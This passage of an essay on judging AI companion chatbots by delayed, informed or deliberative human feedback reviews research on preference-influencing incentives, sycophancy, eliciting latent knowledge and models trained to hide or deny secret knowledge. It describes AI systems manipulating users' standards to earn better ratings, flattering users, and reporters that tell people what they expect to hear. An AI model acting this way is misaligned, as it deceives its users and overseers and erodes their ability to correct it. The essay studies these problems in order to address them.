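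The theory behind RLHS does not cover this problem. Liang and colleagues prove that as hindsight extends further into the future, a rater's comparisons come closer to those she would make if she could see all of it. The maximum error shrinks by a constant factor with each additional step. If the future counts for 10 per cent less with each month, another year of hindsight cuts the maximum error to 28 per cent of its previous size. But the proof assumes that the rater's preferences θ stay fixed, and Mara's preferences change in the fourth version of her app.

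### When the AI can change the standard

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) drops the assumption that preferences are fixed. In the paper's model, a person's preferences, beliefs and emotions can change at every step, and the AI's actions affect how they change. The mathematics then no longer determines which version of the person should score the AI.

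Carroll and colleagues' main example is Bob, whom an AI can turn into a conspiracy theorist by showing him conspiracy content. At first, Bob hates the idea and scores the first exposure at −100. Once converted, he scores each further exposure at +100. If each exposure is scored as Bob rates it at the time, the total returns to zero at the second step and is positive from the third onwards. If Bob's final views are used to score every exposure, converting him is the best policy even when there is only one step, because his original objection no longer counts. Carroll and colleagues call this second way of scoring "carte blanche for influence incentives".

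Delayed endorsement scores an AI in the same way, since Mara in the spring judges what happened to her in the autumn. Carroll and colleagues point out that ordinary RLHF is similar, because raters judge a reply after reading it and the reply can influence them. The incentive to influence raters therefore exists without the delay, but waiting can give the AI months to influence Mara instead of a minute.

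Shorter delays are not always safer. Carroll and colleagues show that lengthening the period over which an AI optimizes makes slow kinds of influence possible and lets the AI be rewarded for them, but can also expose harms that a short period hides. Clickbait gets the next click but makes people trust the site less, so a system that optimizes over a longer period may learn to avoid it. In Mara's case, no length of delay is right for both the second and fourth versions of the app, because a rating after one week comes too early to catch the loss of her friends in the second, while a rating after nine months leaves time for the change of standards in the fourth.

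A developer also can't tell from the numbers alone whether an influence was bad. Suppose a girl hates violin practice at ten but is glad at twenty that her teacher kept her at it. Her scores could be exactly the same as Bob's, but many people would say that the teacher did well. Carroll and colleagues note that in their own examples, too, changing the story without changing the mathematics can make an influence look welcome. Somebody therefore has to decide, separately from the ratings, which changes are legitimate.

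### Judging the whole by how it ends

A more recent proposal gives the final preferences an official role. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, argue that AI systems will inevitably shape what people want, so developers should regulate that influence instead of treating preferences as fixed. One of their conditions is "reflective endorsement", which they write as

D(τ; θ_T) ≤ ε

Here τ is the whole course of events, including what the AI did and how the person's beliefs and preferences changed. θ_T is her preferences at the end, and D measures how dissatisfied she would be with τ, looking back, compared with a readily available alternative. The AI's behaviour is acceptable only if D stays below a tolerance ε.

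The motive is the same as for delayed endorsement. But the person's later preferences, θ_T, are part of τ, so their dissatisfaction D can fall either because events went better or because their preferences came to fit whatever happened. Suppose Mara's dissatisfaction with her year is 8 out of 10 by her January standard and 2 by her September standard. If the tolerance is 3, the app passes, even if all it did was change her standard.

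Kanwal and Tran include other conditions that should block the crudest ways of doing this. A system must not worsen factual errors that affect what people want. Another condition limits how far and how fast a system may move someone's preferences from where they would have gone under a comparison policy. A third concerns conflict between a person's short-term wants and deeper values, and a fourth requires the system to keep her options open when it is unsure what she wants. Together these would rule out converting Bob in an afternoon or persuading him with invented facts.

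Mara's case is harder because her standard drifts over nine months and she need not believe anything false. Whether the limit on influence catches this drift depends on the size of the limit and on what her preferences are compared with. They may have moved a long way compared with having no app, but hardly at all compared with a year of letters from an undemanding human penfriend. Kanwal and Tran suggest that the right comparison depends on the context, and that in education it might be a human tutor. They leave this choice and the size of the limits open, and say that both involve value judgments.

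The limit as written also has a gap, because it compares only a person's average expected preferences under two policies. If an app is equally likely to make someone ten points more devoted to her friends or ten points less, the average doesn't change and the app counts as having no influence. A developer would do better to compare the full range of outcomes. Nobody has yet trained a system under these conditions, so it is unclear how they would work in practice.

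### Taking away the incentive

Carroll and colleagues compare eight methods of scoring an AI when preferences can change. They find that every method either permits influence people may not want or is so cautious that the AI can do very little. The table applies five of the alternatives to Mara's app.

| How the company scores the app | What it gives up |
|---|---|
| By Mara's standard in January | Any credit for helping her learn something that changes her mind |
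| By the standard she would have had without the app | Improvements that would not have happened anyway |
| By her standard at the time, but only if the app leaves her preferences as they would have been | Most conversations worth having |
| By the next reply alone | Protection from slow harms, and from flattery that works at once |
| By whether every version of her would prefer the app to no app | Almost everything, if her versions disagree enough |

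The January standard is the easiest of these to use, because the company can record it before Jonah has said anything. But if Mara believed in January that only lonely people talk to chatbots, the company would penalize Jonah for evenings that helped her. An earlier standard can also push someone into a life they dislike. Carroll and colleagues adapt Derek Parfit's example of a man whose greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would be miserable as one. An AI that serves his original ambition gets him to write poetry and keeps him at it, however unhappy he becomes.

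The company could try to avoid this by updating the standard every January. But by the second January, a year with Jonah would have helped to form the standard it recorded.

Requiring every version of a person to approve is the most cautious option. Kanwal and Tran object that it would often mean doing nothing, which is a serious fault in a rule for deciding what an AI may do but less serious in a rule for choosing training data. A company could train only on the conversations that Mara approves of by both her January and September standards. It would lose some of the most interesting cases, including those where she had changed her mind for good reasons, but the app could no longer receive a good label just by getting the later Mara's approval.

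Another approach is to keep the standard but limit the AI's access to the rater. The company could use Mara's spring rating to train only on Jonah's first-week messages, so his later messages would earn no reward for raising that rating. This removes the most direct incentive to influence her rating. But a first-week message could still earn a reward for starting a habit that makes her fonder of him by spring. And since the same model writes all his messages, what it learns from the first-week messages will also affect the later ones.

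The company could also stop contact between Mara and Jonah before she gives her rating. A two-week break would keep Jonah from influencing her just before she answers, but the effects of the previous months would remain. Ending contact after the first week would remove much more of his influence, but it would also prevent the harm that the delay was meant to reveal, since a week of evenings is too short for her to lose her friends.

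A randomized trial could at least measure how much the continued contact matters. The company would assign some volunteers to stop after a week and others to carry on, then ask all of them in the spring to rate only the first week. Suppose those who stopped rate it at 55 out of 100 and those who carried on rate it at 70. Both groups had the same kind of first week, so the 15-point difference must come from what happened afterwards. It could mean that Jonah had persuaded the second group to think better of that week, or that months of experience had taught them to appreciate something the first group had no chance to notice.

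## Which counterfeits would all three kinds of judgment miss?

In the fourth version of Mara's app, months of use change her idea of friendship. A company could apply all three proposals to her at once, and she would still sincerely call Jonah a real friend.

### How a changed standard survives scrutiny

By September, Mara has come to care more about a friend being available to her than about turning up for a friend herself. The delay gave that change time to happen. She now judges the winter evenings by the newer standard, so they look better to her than they did at the time.

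The briefing doesn't help. The company tells her that Jonah has never needed anything from her. In January she would have counted that against him, but in September it is one of the things she likes most about him, so hearing it makes her surer of her answer. She has the fact right and disagrees with her earlier self only about whether it is good or bad.

Then a neutral interviewer asks what she and her friends have done for each other. Mara recalls the night drive to hospital and decides that a good friend would have called a taxi. Deliberation works largely by comparing a verdict with a person's other convictions. The question might have exposed the conflict in May, when she half believed both standards, but by September she has few convictions left that contradict her answer of yes.

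Ibrahim and colleagues may have observed an early stage of this process. They had 592 people discuss a personal situation with either a sycophantic or a neutral AI, then asked them how they expected a talk about it with a friend, partner or relative to go. After one conversation, people who had used the sycophantic AI expected to need more effort to make that person understand them (d = 0.18). They also felt more strongly that they had already talked about the situation enough (d = 0.26).

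In the three-week trial, the drop in people's satisfaction with their social lives depended on how close the AI came to making them feel as understood as the people around them did. How understood the AI made them feel did not explain the drop by itself. A further test with 1,099 people found no sign that one sycophantic conversation made them blame the other person in a conflict more. So friends may come to seem worse to people who believe nothing false about them. These effects are small, though, and expecting a conversation to be hard work is a much smaller change than forming a new idea of friendship.

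For *The Arc of Artificial Romance*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 people who had been in a romantic relationship with an AI as young adults. One man treated Grok, xAI's assistant, as "the perfect model" and said that comparing people with it helped him notice their faults. Another had come to want a partner who was "a little more obedient", though he knew this wasn't realistic. But a woman whose ex-boyfriend never listened had learned from her chatbot to look for someone who would, and hardly anyone would say this corrupted her standards. These accounts can't show that the AI caused the changes, but they suggest that a company would be wrong to assume that every change in standards is harmful.

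### Borrowing another standard

If the company doubts Mara's standard, it could ask people who have never used a companion app to read about her year and judge it by a standard that Jonah had no part in forming. But they don't know what the evenings are like, and many would disapprove before reading her account. Two of Chen and Hiniker's participants hid their relationships, one from friends who strongly oppose AI and the other because he expected people to call him crazy. A panel of such people might reject a good companion as readily as a bad one. People who have never used a companion app are also getting harder to find. Chen and Hiniker cite a survey in which 79.5 per cent of 18- to 24-year-olds in Britain and the United States had some experience with AI companions or chatbots.

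The company could score the app by one standard it considers correct, which Carroll and colleagues call a "privileged reward". This can also backfire, as in their example of the unhappy poet. If the panel values dinners with friends, the app might push Mara into so many that she comes to dread them.

The company could instead follow Mill and ask people who have known both kinds of friendship. They know what the evenings are like and what it is like when a friend needs them, but they disagree. One woman in Chen and Hiniker's study ended her AI relationship because it lacked depth. Her companion could discuss a film, but "she wasn't seeing it". The man who admired Grok had known people all his life and thought relationships with AI were far better. Another woman keeps both kinds of relationship and says this gives her a clearer idea of what people can realistically do. She sounds like the best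 judge of the three, but it is hard to say so without being swayed by her conclusion, and Rawls's rule was to choose judges for their habits of thought, not their conclusions. A deeper difficulty is that such judges need experience with companions, which is what changed Mara's standard.

Her own January standard avoids both problems, but it can preserve an early prejudice about chatbots. It also may not have been settled. Kanwal and Tran review evidence that people often form a preference while answering a question about it, so the question's wording helps create the answer. Mara may have formed her standard only when the company asked her what a friend was. Kanwal and Tran also cite feminist scholarship arguing that unequal power shapes what people want in matters such as care and obedience. If Mara grew up learning that women drop everything when someone needs them, her old standard may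 have deserved some revision, and Jonah may have helped her by changing it.

These judges have different faults, so their agreement is some evidence. If the outsiders, the people who have known both and the January Mara all reject a friendship that the September Mara endorses, the company has good reason to keep her endorsement out of the training data. If they disagree, the company should at least record whose standard produced each label.

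### When the facts come from the system

So far, Mara's briefing has been true. But nobody at the company can read ten months of messages for every user, so an AI model would probably write the briefing, quite possibly the same model that writes Jonah's messages. Anyone can check "312 hours" against a log, but a claim that Jonah's messages did not discourage Mara from calling her friends is much harder to check, because it depends on thousands of messages and on what she would have done without them. If that claim is false, Mara will deliberate carefully from a false premise. Waiting may not expose the error either, just as some Claude users kept false beliefs that nothing in their lives contradicted.

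Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) describe a general form of this problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge*. They imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. A model predicts what the camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, and the AI picks the sequence whose predicted video people rate best. Some sequences are too complicated for people to follow. One might stop a thief, while another lets the thief take the diamond and replaces it with a convincing fake. The videos look the same, so people rate them the same. But the model presumably had to predict the fake in order to predict the second video, so it has information that the raters need.

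Training an extra component, a "reporter", to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there would not reliably solve this. People can label only the scenes they understand, and two very different reporters would get all of those right. A "direct translator" puts the model's own information about the scene into human terms, while a "human simulator" answers with what a person would conclude from the video and the actions. When there is a perfect fake, the translator's answer is that the diamond is gone and the simulator's is that it is still there. If the labels contain human mistakes, training favours the simulator, because it reproduces them.

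Better raters don't solve this, since a reporter can simulate a better rater. Christiano and colleagues present the argument as a game in which a builder proposes a training method and a breaker looks for a case where it fails. Several of the builder's proposals resemble informed judgment.

| How the builder improves the labels | How the method could still fail |
|---|---|
| A person secretly tampers with the vault, then labels the result | The reporter simulates a more careful observer, who checks for every trick a person could think of |
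| AI assistants teach people more about how the world works | The reporter simulates the best-taught person, and misses tricks that would cost too much to teach |
| People adopt the most predictive picture of the world that a search can find | That picture may contain nothing recognizable as a diamond, so people can label only what the camera shows |

This is a worst-case argument, in which Christiano and colleagues reject a method once they can describe one plausible case where it fails, however unlikely. They also limit themselves to plain facts, such as whether the diamond is in the room. With a solution, Mara might therefore learn what Jonah's messages did to her habits, but not whether she and Jonah were friends.

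### Getting models to say what they know

In 2021 Christiano and colleagues were optimistic about making significant progress within a year. Their organization, the Alignment Research Center, later held a prize for proposals, and its *ELK prize results* shows how hard the worst case is. One proposal was to reward reporters whose answers vary more with the model's internal state, since a translator should respond to details that a human observer can't see. But a simulator could vary its answers more without making them more truthful, by using the internal state to choose at random among the situations a person would consider possible.

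Experiments on actual language models have gone better. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) summarizes findings that models can often estimate whether their own answers are correct, and that researchers can recover truth-related information from a model's internal activity without labelled examples. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) describes models trained to use a fact, such as the user's gender, while denying knowledge of it. A second model then tries to discover the fact.

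*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) studies models whose developers trained them to censor political topics, rather than models with planted secrets. These models gave many false answers but occasionally a correct one. Several methods made their answers more truthful, including first showing the model examples of truthful answers to other questions. Asking a model to judge its own answers caught falsehoods nearly as well as asking an uncensored model to judge them. No method removed every false answer.

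Other researchers train one language model to answer questions about another's internal activity, which could in principle give a company a source of facts other than Jonah's own account. But *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) reports that further training can leave the answering model unable to detect particular concepts, so the company would have to check that model too.

These methods make it harder for a model to hide something that people already know. In the experiments with planted secrets and censored topics, the researchers could score each method because they had the right answers. That isn't possible for the perfect fake in the vault, where nobody knows the right answer. A method that does well in the experiments may have found a translator, which reports what the model knows, or a simulator of what a very well-informed researcher would say.

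### Expert readers and fine-tuned prose

Instead of relying on the system's own account, a company might hire experts to judge its output directly. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, tested how long such expertise remains reliable. They asked 28 writers from leading American graduate programmes, and several AI models, to write passages of up to 450 words in the style of 50 celebrated authors. The writers and 516 college-educated general readers then compared human and AI passages without knowing which was which. No writer judged their own work.

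At first the researchers gave the AI models only instructions and examples. The experts strongly preferred the human passages, while the general readers thought the AI passages better written. The researchers then fine-tuned ChatGPT separately for 30 of the authors, training it further on each author's complete works. After that, an expert had a 58 per cent chance of preferring the AI passage for its writing and a 74 per cent chance of finding it closer to the author's style. Fine-tuning a model and generating 100,000 words with it cost a median of $81 per author.

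These experts' preference reversed, so that they tended to prefer the AI, after ChatGPT had learned from better examples. Nobody had trained it on their verdicts, whereas in the best-of-a-thousand calculation a judge fails because a search finds the answers she gets wrong. The experts' agreement with one another couldn't have served as a warning either, because it rose after fine-tuning. For writing quality it went from 0.41 to 0.67, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

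It is less clear that the experts had lost the ability to detect AI. The researchers asked them which passage was better, not who had written it, so a reader could have suspected a machine and still preferred its passage. The direct evidence on detection comes from a leading software detector, which flagged 97 per cent of the AI passages before fine-tuning and 3 per cent afterwards. Chakrabarty and colleagues also found that, before fine-tuning, clichés and other features of style explained about 16 per cent of the link between a passage looking like AI and the experts preferring the other one. After fine-tuning, they explained almost none of it. The experts had apparently relied partly on flaws that happened to be common in machine writing at the time.

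If the good is well-written prose, the fine-tuned passages may be genuine. Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026), in *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, interviewed 21 of the writers after revealing which passages were AI-generated. Some questioned their own criteria, and one admitted looking mainly for readability. Others now valued writing for the process and intention behind it. One described writing as "a way of seeing or a way of thinking" that AI eliminates.

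That could be an insight, or they could be justifying the verdict they would rather have given. The experiment can't settle which, because the human passages were odd examples of a writer's own way of seeing. The writers were paid to write in somebody else's voice from a summary of somebody else's scene, so a reader who cares about an author's own vision could object to both passages.

A company could similarly fine-tune Jonah on messages between real friends. Mara might then fail to recognize canned sympathy, even if she has had many friends. She would do better to rely on things the training doesn't reproduce, such as whether anyone brings groceries when she breaks her ankle. But that test could eventually fail too, because a company could add grocery deliveries.

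### If nobody could ever tell

If an imitation of friendship became so good that no informed and reflective person could ever tell the difference, someone might ask what is supposed to be missing from it.

People who think that something is missing often start with a deceived spouse. A husband has an affair for thirty years, and his wife dies without finding out. Her marriage felt to her just as a faithful one would have, yet most people think it was worse than she believed. Thomas Nagel argued in *Death* (1970) that discovering a betrayal makes us unhappy because betrayal is bad, and that betrayal isn't bad merely because discovering it would make us unhappy. That seems right, and it explains why the wife, if she had found out, would have been upset about the past thirty years as well as the years ahead.

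But informed judgment would catch this case, because the husband knows the truth and his wife would change her verdict if he told her. Nozick's experience machine has the same limitation as an example, since the people who refuse to plug in know that it is a machine. Both examples support the view that a good life takes more than good experiences, but in each of them someone could discover the difference.

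Nelson Goodman came closer in *Languages of Art* (1968), where he asked whether a painting can differ aesthetically from a perfect fake for a viewer who can't tell them apart today. Goodman thought that knowing which one is the fake already matters to her, because it tells her there may be a difference she can learn to see and changes how she looks at them now. His example was Han van Meegeren, whose fake Vermeers fooled the leading experts. Once people knew which paintings were van Meegeren's and could compare them as a group, even amateurs could see how different they were from Vermeer's. Mara might likewise learn to hear something in Jonah's messages that she misses now, but only if somebody tells her which messages are his.

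The remaining counterfeits are those that no one will ever be able to tell from the original. Goodman replied that nobody can establish by looking that a fake is of this kind, since someone might always find a difference later. So anyone who says that two pictures have the same aesthetic value because they are indistinguishable is relying on something other than what they can see. This challenges the argument for equal value but doesn't show that a perfect fake lacks anything.

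Robert Hopkins sets out the sceptic's two premises in *Aesthetics, Experience & Discrimination*. An aesthetic feature must make a difference to someone's experience of the object, and it can do so only if that person can tell objects that have it from objects that don't. It follows that perfect doubles have the same aesthetic value. If we replace "aesthetic feature" with "what makes friendship worth having", the argument implies that perfect counterfeits are impossible.

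Hopkins rejects the second premise. Kendall Walton imagined a society that makes "guernicas", works with the colours and shapes of Picasso's painting but moulded in relief. People there might find Picasso's flat version lifeless, while we find the same surface violent. Experience can therefore change with what we know, even when we couldn't tell the objects apart by looking. The studies in which people rated identical replies differently depending on the stated author seem to be further examples. Hopkins adds that a changed experience need not reveal anything about the object. A comedian can make us hear silly English sentences in an Italian aria without teaching us anything about the aria.

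The sceptic also has arguments that do not depend on art. Derek Parfit imagined meeting a stranger with a serious illness, hoping she recovers, and never learning that she did. Her recovery fulfils his wish, but it is odd to say that it makes his life go better. Perhaps a friend's hidden motives are equally remote from Mara's life. Roger Crisp suggests in *Hedonism Reconsidered* (2006) that we may value achievements apart from any pleasure they bring because people who valued them that way have tended to do well. The same might be true of wanting sincere friends, since insincere ones usually let us down in the end. Our unease about a perfect fake would then come from a habit that is useful with ordinary fakes but not with one that never lets us down.

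Parfit's stranger is a weak comparison, because she plays no further part in Parfit's life, while the friend is half of the friendship. Crisp's explanation is harder to dismiss. But much of the sceptic's case depends on what "tell" means. A historian can find out that a painting was original for its time, even though nobody can see this just by looking at it. Mara may be unable to tell from the messages whether anyone cares about her, but the company knows a good deal about how it trained Jonah and what he is for. To be undetectable by any means, a counterfeit would have to leave no trace in its history, its inner workings or its later behaviour. Few of the counterfeits that developers worry about are like that, though counterfeit feelings in a language model might be, if no test for feelings is possible even in principle.

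If the sceptic is right about those few cases, a fully informed and considered yes is the correct label, and the company can stop looking for anything beyond it. The same follows if such verdicts constitute value. A sceptic who thinks that only experience matters must also accept labels from users who are happily deceived and will never find out. By that reasoning, the company in the first version of Mara's app could improve her life by hiding the truth about Jonah more carefully.

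If Goodman's side is right, a judge's considered approval shows only that the judge found nothing wrong, and the company shouldn't record it as "genuine friendship". Even better raters would give an undetectable counterfeit the same label as the real thing, so a reward model trained on their labels couldn't learn to score one above the other. The company would have to rely on rules about how it builds the system, such as a ban on training Jonah to claim feelings that nobody can confirm.

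## What does each proposal cost, and can the cost be cut?

Most counterfeits leave some trace, and a company can look for it by asking Mara again in the spring, briefing her, or interviewing her. Each of these costs far more than having her press a thumbs-up button, which takes a second. The company has to decide how many considered judgments to pay for, and whether a cheaper method would work nearly as well.

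### What $100,000 buys

Slides on a study by Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues, *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments* (2018), tentatively estimate that a careful label takes two hours of an expert's time and costs perhaps $100. That still looks about right, since AITraining.jobs's *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs* (2026) gave a median advertised rate of $50 an hour for work training AI systems in December 2026. Specialists can cost much more. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) describes advertisements offering that rate to civil rights attorneys. Some questions also take longer. Ought, a research organization that worked on the 2018 study, estimates in *Predicting Slow Judgments* that one careful judgment could take five hours.

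Quick labels cost between a fraction of a cent and a dollar or two. In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) assume that a person's choice between two answers costs $1.30, a low estimate based on what an earlier project paid its crowd workers. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports costs of 10 to 70 cents for choices that took ten seconds to five minutes. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), having a person label a TikTok comment for hate speech cost about 8 cents.

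| Kind of label | Price each | Labels for $100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison written and judged by AI | $0.0102 | 9.8 million |
| Simple verdict on a comment | $0.083 | 1.2 million |
| A person's choice between two answers | $1.30 | 77,000 |
| Two hours at the median advertised rate | $100 | 1,000 |
| Five hours at the same rate | $250 | 400 |
| Two hours of a lawyer's time | $800 | 125 |

Hiring Mara would cost less than hiring a lawyer, and she knows more about her own evenings. Two hours of her time would cost about $32 at the £12 an hour that Kirk and colleagues paid their participants, so the same budget would buy about 3,100 labels, still only one for every 25 quick choices.

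The extra quick labels help with random mistakes but not with a mistake that most raters share. Suppose 60 per cent of users call their companion a real friend in a quick rating, but only 40 per cent would after due consideration. With 77,000 quick labels, the company would know the first figure to within about 0.4 percentage points, and with 1,000 considered labels, it would know the second to within about 3. The quick estimate would still be 20 points away from the answer the company wanted.

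Comparisons of cheap and expensive labels can easily miss benefits that appear only after months of use. Banerjee and colleagues spent equal sums on human and AI-generated preference data and trained small open models on each. A few hundred dollars of AI-generated data was enough to do well. Human data caught up on helpfulness only at a much larger budget, and it never caught up on summaries. But another AI model scored the results from single answers, much as a quick rater would. The experiment therefore shows which data raises those scores for less money, but it couldn't have detected a benefit that takes months to appear.

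### What waiting costs

Delayed endorsement takes little of the rater's time, but many raters never give the second answer. The browser extension BITE obtained follow-up ratings for 71 of 182 conversations (39 per cent). Kirk and colleagues, who paid bonuses for completed weeks and let people miss one session a week, kept 1,820 of their 2,028 participants (90 per cent) until the final session four weeks later. Even in a separate group who had a single conversation, 86.5 per cent came back a month later. A company that emails a survey to its former users would probably get a response rate closer to BITE's.

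Missing answers matter because the people who don't reply may differ from those who do. Suppose a company asks 100 users, 39 answer, and 30 of those say yes. The share among respondents is 77 per cent, but the share among all 100 could be anywhere from 30 to 91 per cent, depending on the other 61. If 90 had answered and 69 had said yes, the share among respondents would still be 77 per cent, but the possible range would shrink to between 69 and 79. Paying to find the people who left can therefore be a better use of money than surveying more of the people who stayed.

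Some of BITE's answers are probably missing because no matching email arrived to trigger the question, not because participants refused to answer. Gebreegziabher and colleagues counted an email as a match only if more than half of all the different words in the email and the conversation appeared in both, so an email that described the same trip in other words would not count. Participants earned between $40 and $100 each, or roughly $4.50 to $11 per follow-up, although the pay also covered daily diaries.

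Timing the question this way reduces users' privacy. BITE stored browsing history on the user's own computer and collected only the part between the conversation and the email, if the user chose to share it. Three of the eight participants still wanted finer control, such as approving individual pages. A version for Mara would be more intrusive, because the relevant events are calls and messages from her friends, who never agreed to take part.

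Even with all that data, the company may not know whether the chatbot caused an outcome, or which messages did. A booking confirmation doesn't show that the chatbot's advice led to the booking. If Mara and Jonah exchange 40 messages an evening for 90 evenings, her spring verdict covers 3,600 messages, and it doesn't identify which ones led her to stop calling her friends. Training on that verdict would reward or penalize all of them, including the harmless ones.

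The company can avoid tracing individual messages by randomly assigning users to two versions of Jonah and comparing their verdicts in the spring. If verdicts on a 100-point scale typically vary by 25 points, it would need about 390 people per version to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 5-point difference. Nearly 800 people would spend a winter using the app to show which of the two versions they prefer. That result could be valuable for a product with millions of users, but it is only one comparison, and a reward model usually learns from thousands.

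By spring the company may also have replaced the model. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains that preference data works best when it comes from the model being trained or a close relative, because different models write differently. A typical data contract runs for about six weeks, and the buyer hopes to see improvement by the fourth or fifth week. Verdicts on last autumn's messages would arrive after that cycle had ended. OpenAI began withdrawing its sycophantic update within days, so a three-month survey would have returned its first results long after the model was gone. Late labels are more useful for lessons that carry over to the next model, such as whether users come to regret a companion that never mentions their other friends.

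### What facts and discussion cost

Most of the cost of informed judgment comes from finding out the truth, and this cost varies enormously with the question. The company already knows that software writes Jonah's messages, and it can include that in a briefing for every user. Checking whether a chatbot correctly described a tenant's rights could take a lawyer two hours, and the result would help with only one conversation. To find out whether Jonah discouraged Mara from calling her friends, a person or another AI system would have to read months of private messages.

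A briefing can also damage the experience it is about. A reader who learns the murderer's name in chapter two can give a well-informed rating of the novel, but knowing the name has spoiled the experience she was supposed to rate. In the study by Kleinert and colleagues, people who thought their partner was an AI wrote less and felt less close. Raters also can't forget a briefing on request, so each person can give an uninformed verdict only once. A company can limit the damage by briefing only a few hundred consenting testers, but it should still tell all users what they are entitled to know, such as whether Jonah is a person.

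The company's main expense for deliberation is raters' time. Fifty people working 12 hours each at £12 an hour would cost £7,200 (about $9,600) before travel, food or childcare. Discussion in pairs also requires two people who disagree to be free at the same time. People who can spare a weekend differ from those who can't. For example, someone who looks after a parent at night may have good reason to value a companion that answers at three in the morning, but she is unlikely to be able to take part. Higher pay and short sessions at odd hours would help, though a tired carer may not deliberate well in twenty minutes at midnight.

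| | Asking again later | Giving the facts | Deliberating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | A few dollars per answer, more to keep people from leaving | Anything from one sentence to days of research | Hours of pay per rater |
| Time | Weeks or months | Minutes, once somebody knows the facts | Hours, or a weekend for a group |
| Lost responses | People who quit or miss the follow-up | People who would rather not know | People with no time to spare |
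| Privacy | Records of what users did afterwards | Someone may have to read the conversations | Raters explain their private lives to an interviewer or strangers |
| Burden on raters | Repeated questions | Possibly a spoiled experience | Effort, and perhaps new doubts about good friendships |

Combining the proposals also combines their costs. The simulated hindsight that Liang and colleagues tested avoids the wait and most of the payments, but using it for Mara would require a trustworthy simulation of her winter.

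### Predicting the slow answer from quick ones

A company could collect many quick judgments and a few slow ones, then train a model to predict the slow ones it didn't collect. Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues tried this before modern language models existed, in *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning* (2018). They gathered more than 25,000 judgments from over 800 people on two tasks. In one, people compared quantities by rough estimation, such as whether a blue whale weighs less than 50,000 kilograms. In the other, they judged whether statements by American politicians and journalists were true, and could research the statements online.

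Each person gave a probability at three time limits. For the estimation questions, people had 15 seconds for a first answer, another minute to revise it, and three more minutes to revise it again. For the political statements, they had 30 seconds, then a further minute and a half, then six minutes. The algorithms had to predict a particular person's final probability for a particular question.

Evans and colleagues scored the predictions by mean squared error, the average of the squared gaps between the predicted and actual probabilities. Predicting 50 per cent every time would score 0.138 on the estimation questions and 0.137 on the political ones. The best algorithm scored 0.098 and 0.123. Its typical error was therefore about 31 percentage points rather than 37 on the estimation questions, and 35 rather than 37 on the political ones.

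They also hid about 97 per cent of the slow judgments during training, to imitate a company that can afford only a few. The best scores became 0.112 and 0.127, so the algorithms kept most of their advantage over guessing 50 per cent, though that advantage was small to begin with.

Evans and colleagues blamed their dataset. Slow judgments were more accurate than fast ones, but by less than the researchers had hoped, so there was little change to predict. Most people answered only a handful of questions, and the researchers couldn't rule out that the best two thirds of them were equally skilled. With fewer than 2,500 questions per task, the algorithms also couldn't learn which kinds of question people find hard. The method that did best on the full data pooled everyone's answers to the same question, without using the question's wording or the person's identity. It would therefore have had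 no data to use for a question that nobody had answered yet.

In the study, a hypothetical predictor that was given the true answers, and predicted that everyone would reach them with complete confidence, scored 0.216 and 0.242. This was much worse than guessing 50 per cent, because people often stay unsure after several minutes or end up wrong. A version that was also given the true answers, but predicted the average response people give to true or false statements, scored 0.111 and 0.112 and beat every ordinary algorithm on the political statements. Evans and colleagues concluded that a strong language model able to work out the truth could improve the predictions.

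Models can now read a question nobody has answered, do the arithmetic and look up the politician's record, so they no longer have to learn about the world from 2,500 examples. But if a model reliably finds the truth on questions like these, the company can use its answer instead of predicting what a person would say after eight minutes. Predicting Mara's verdict on Jonah is different because the company wants to know what she would think, and the answer a model would give about the friendship may be a poor guide to that. An interview with her would probably help, as it did in the study by Blair, Larson and Law. Evans and colleagues also tried to collect judgments of this more personal kind, by asking researchers how useful particular papers were for their own work, but too few people volunteered.

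A model that predicts people's slow judgments can look accurate while missing the cases that justify the expense of collecting them. Suppose 95 of every 100 users who quickly call a companion a real friend would say the same after reflection. A model that always repeats the quick answer is then right 95 per cent of the time, but it is wrong about all five users who would change their minds. If conversations like theirs also get the most enthusiastic quick ratings, training an assistant to score well with this model would make them more common. The company should therefore test the model on cases where people changed their minds, and it can find those only by paying for some slow judgments.

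### Asking a few users and predicting the rest

Social media companies already do something similar on a large scale. In 2019 Facebook said it was surveying people about which posts and links were worth their time, and using the answers to rank what it showed them. Cristos Goodrow, then a vice president of engineering at YouTube, described that company's version in a 2021 post. YouTube asks some viewers to rate a video they have watched from one to five stars, and counts the time they spent on it as "valued watchtime" only if they give it four or five. Most people don't fill in the survey for most videos, so YouTube trained a model to predict their answers. It checks the predictions against some real answers kept out of the training data.

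The survey is an inexpensive way to learn that a person watched a video to the end and wished she hadn't, because it requires no interviews and one answer can help rank videos for people who were never asked. But the model that predicts their answers has to work from what the company records, and much of that is clicks, likes and viewing time, including the same clicks the survey was supposed to correct. If people who return every night usually give five stars, the model may predict five stars for a man who returns every night because he can't stop.

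The question also covers only one video at a time. Each of Mara's evenings with Jonah might be worth an hour, and she would say so every morning, even if ninety of them together led her to lose two friends. Holding back some survey answers would not expose this problem, because the predictions would still match the answers even though the question was the wrong one.

Acting on the predictions can also reduce how often people use a product. In November 2020 the *New York Times* reported that Facebook had trained a model to predict which posts users would call "bad for the world", and had tested showing those posts less. People then opened Facebook less often. The company had been willing to collect the judgments but not to lose the visits, so it adopted a weaker version that left visits unchanged.

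### Short-term signs of a long-term result

Economists face the same delay when they evaluate job training, since its effect on a career takes years to appear. Susan Athey, Raj Chetty and colleagues proposed a way to shorten the wait in *The Surrogate Index* (2019). They use older data to learn how several early results, such as employment in the first few quarters, predict a long-term result, then apply that prediction to people in a new programme. In a randomized trial of job training in California, six quarters of employment data would have been enough to estimate the effect on employment over nine years.

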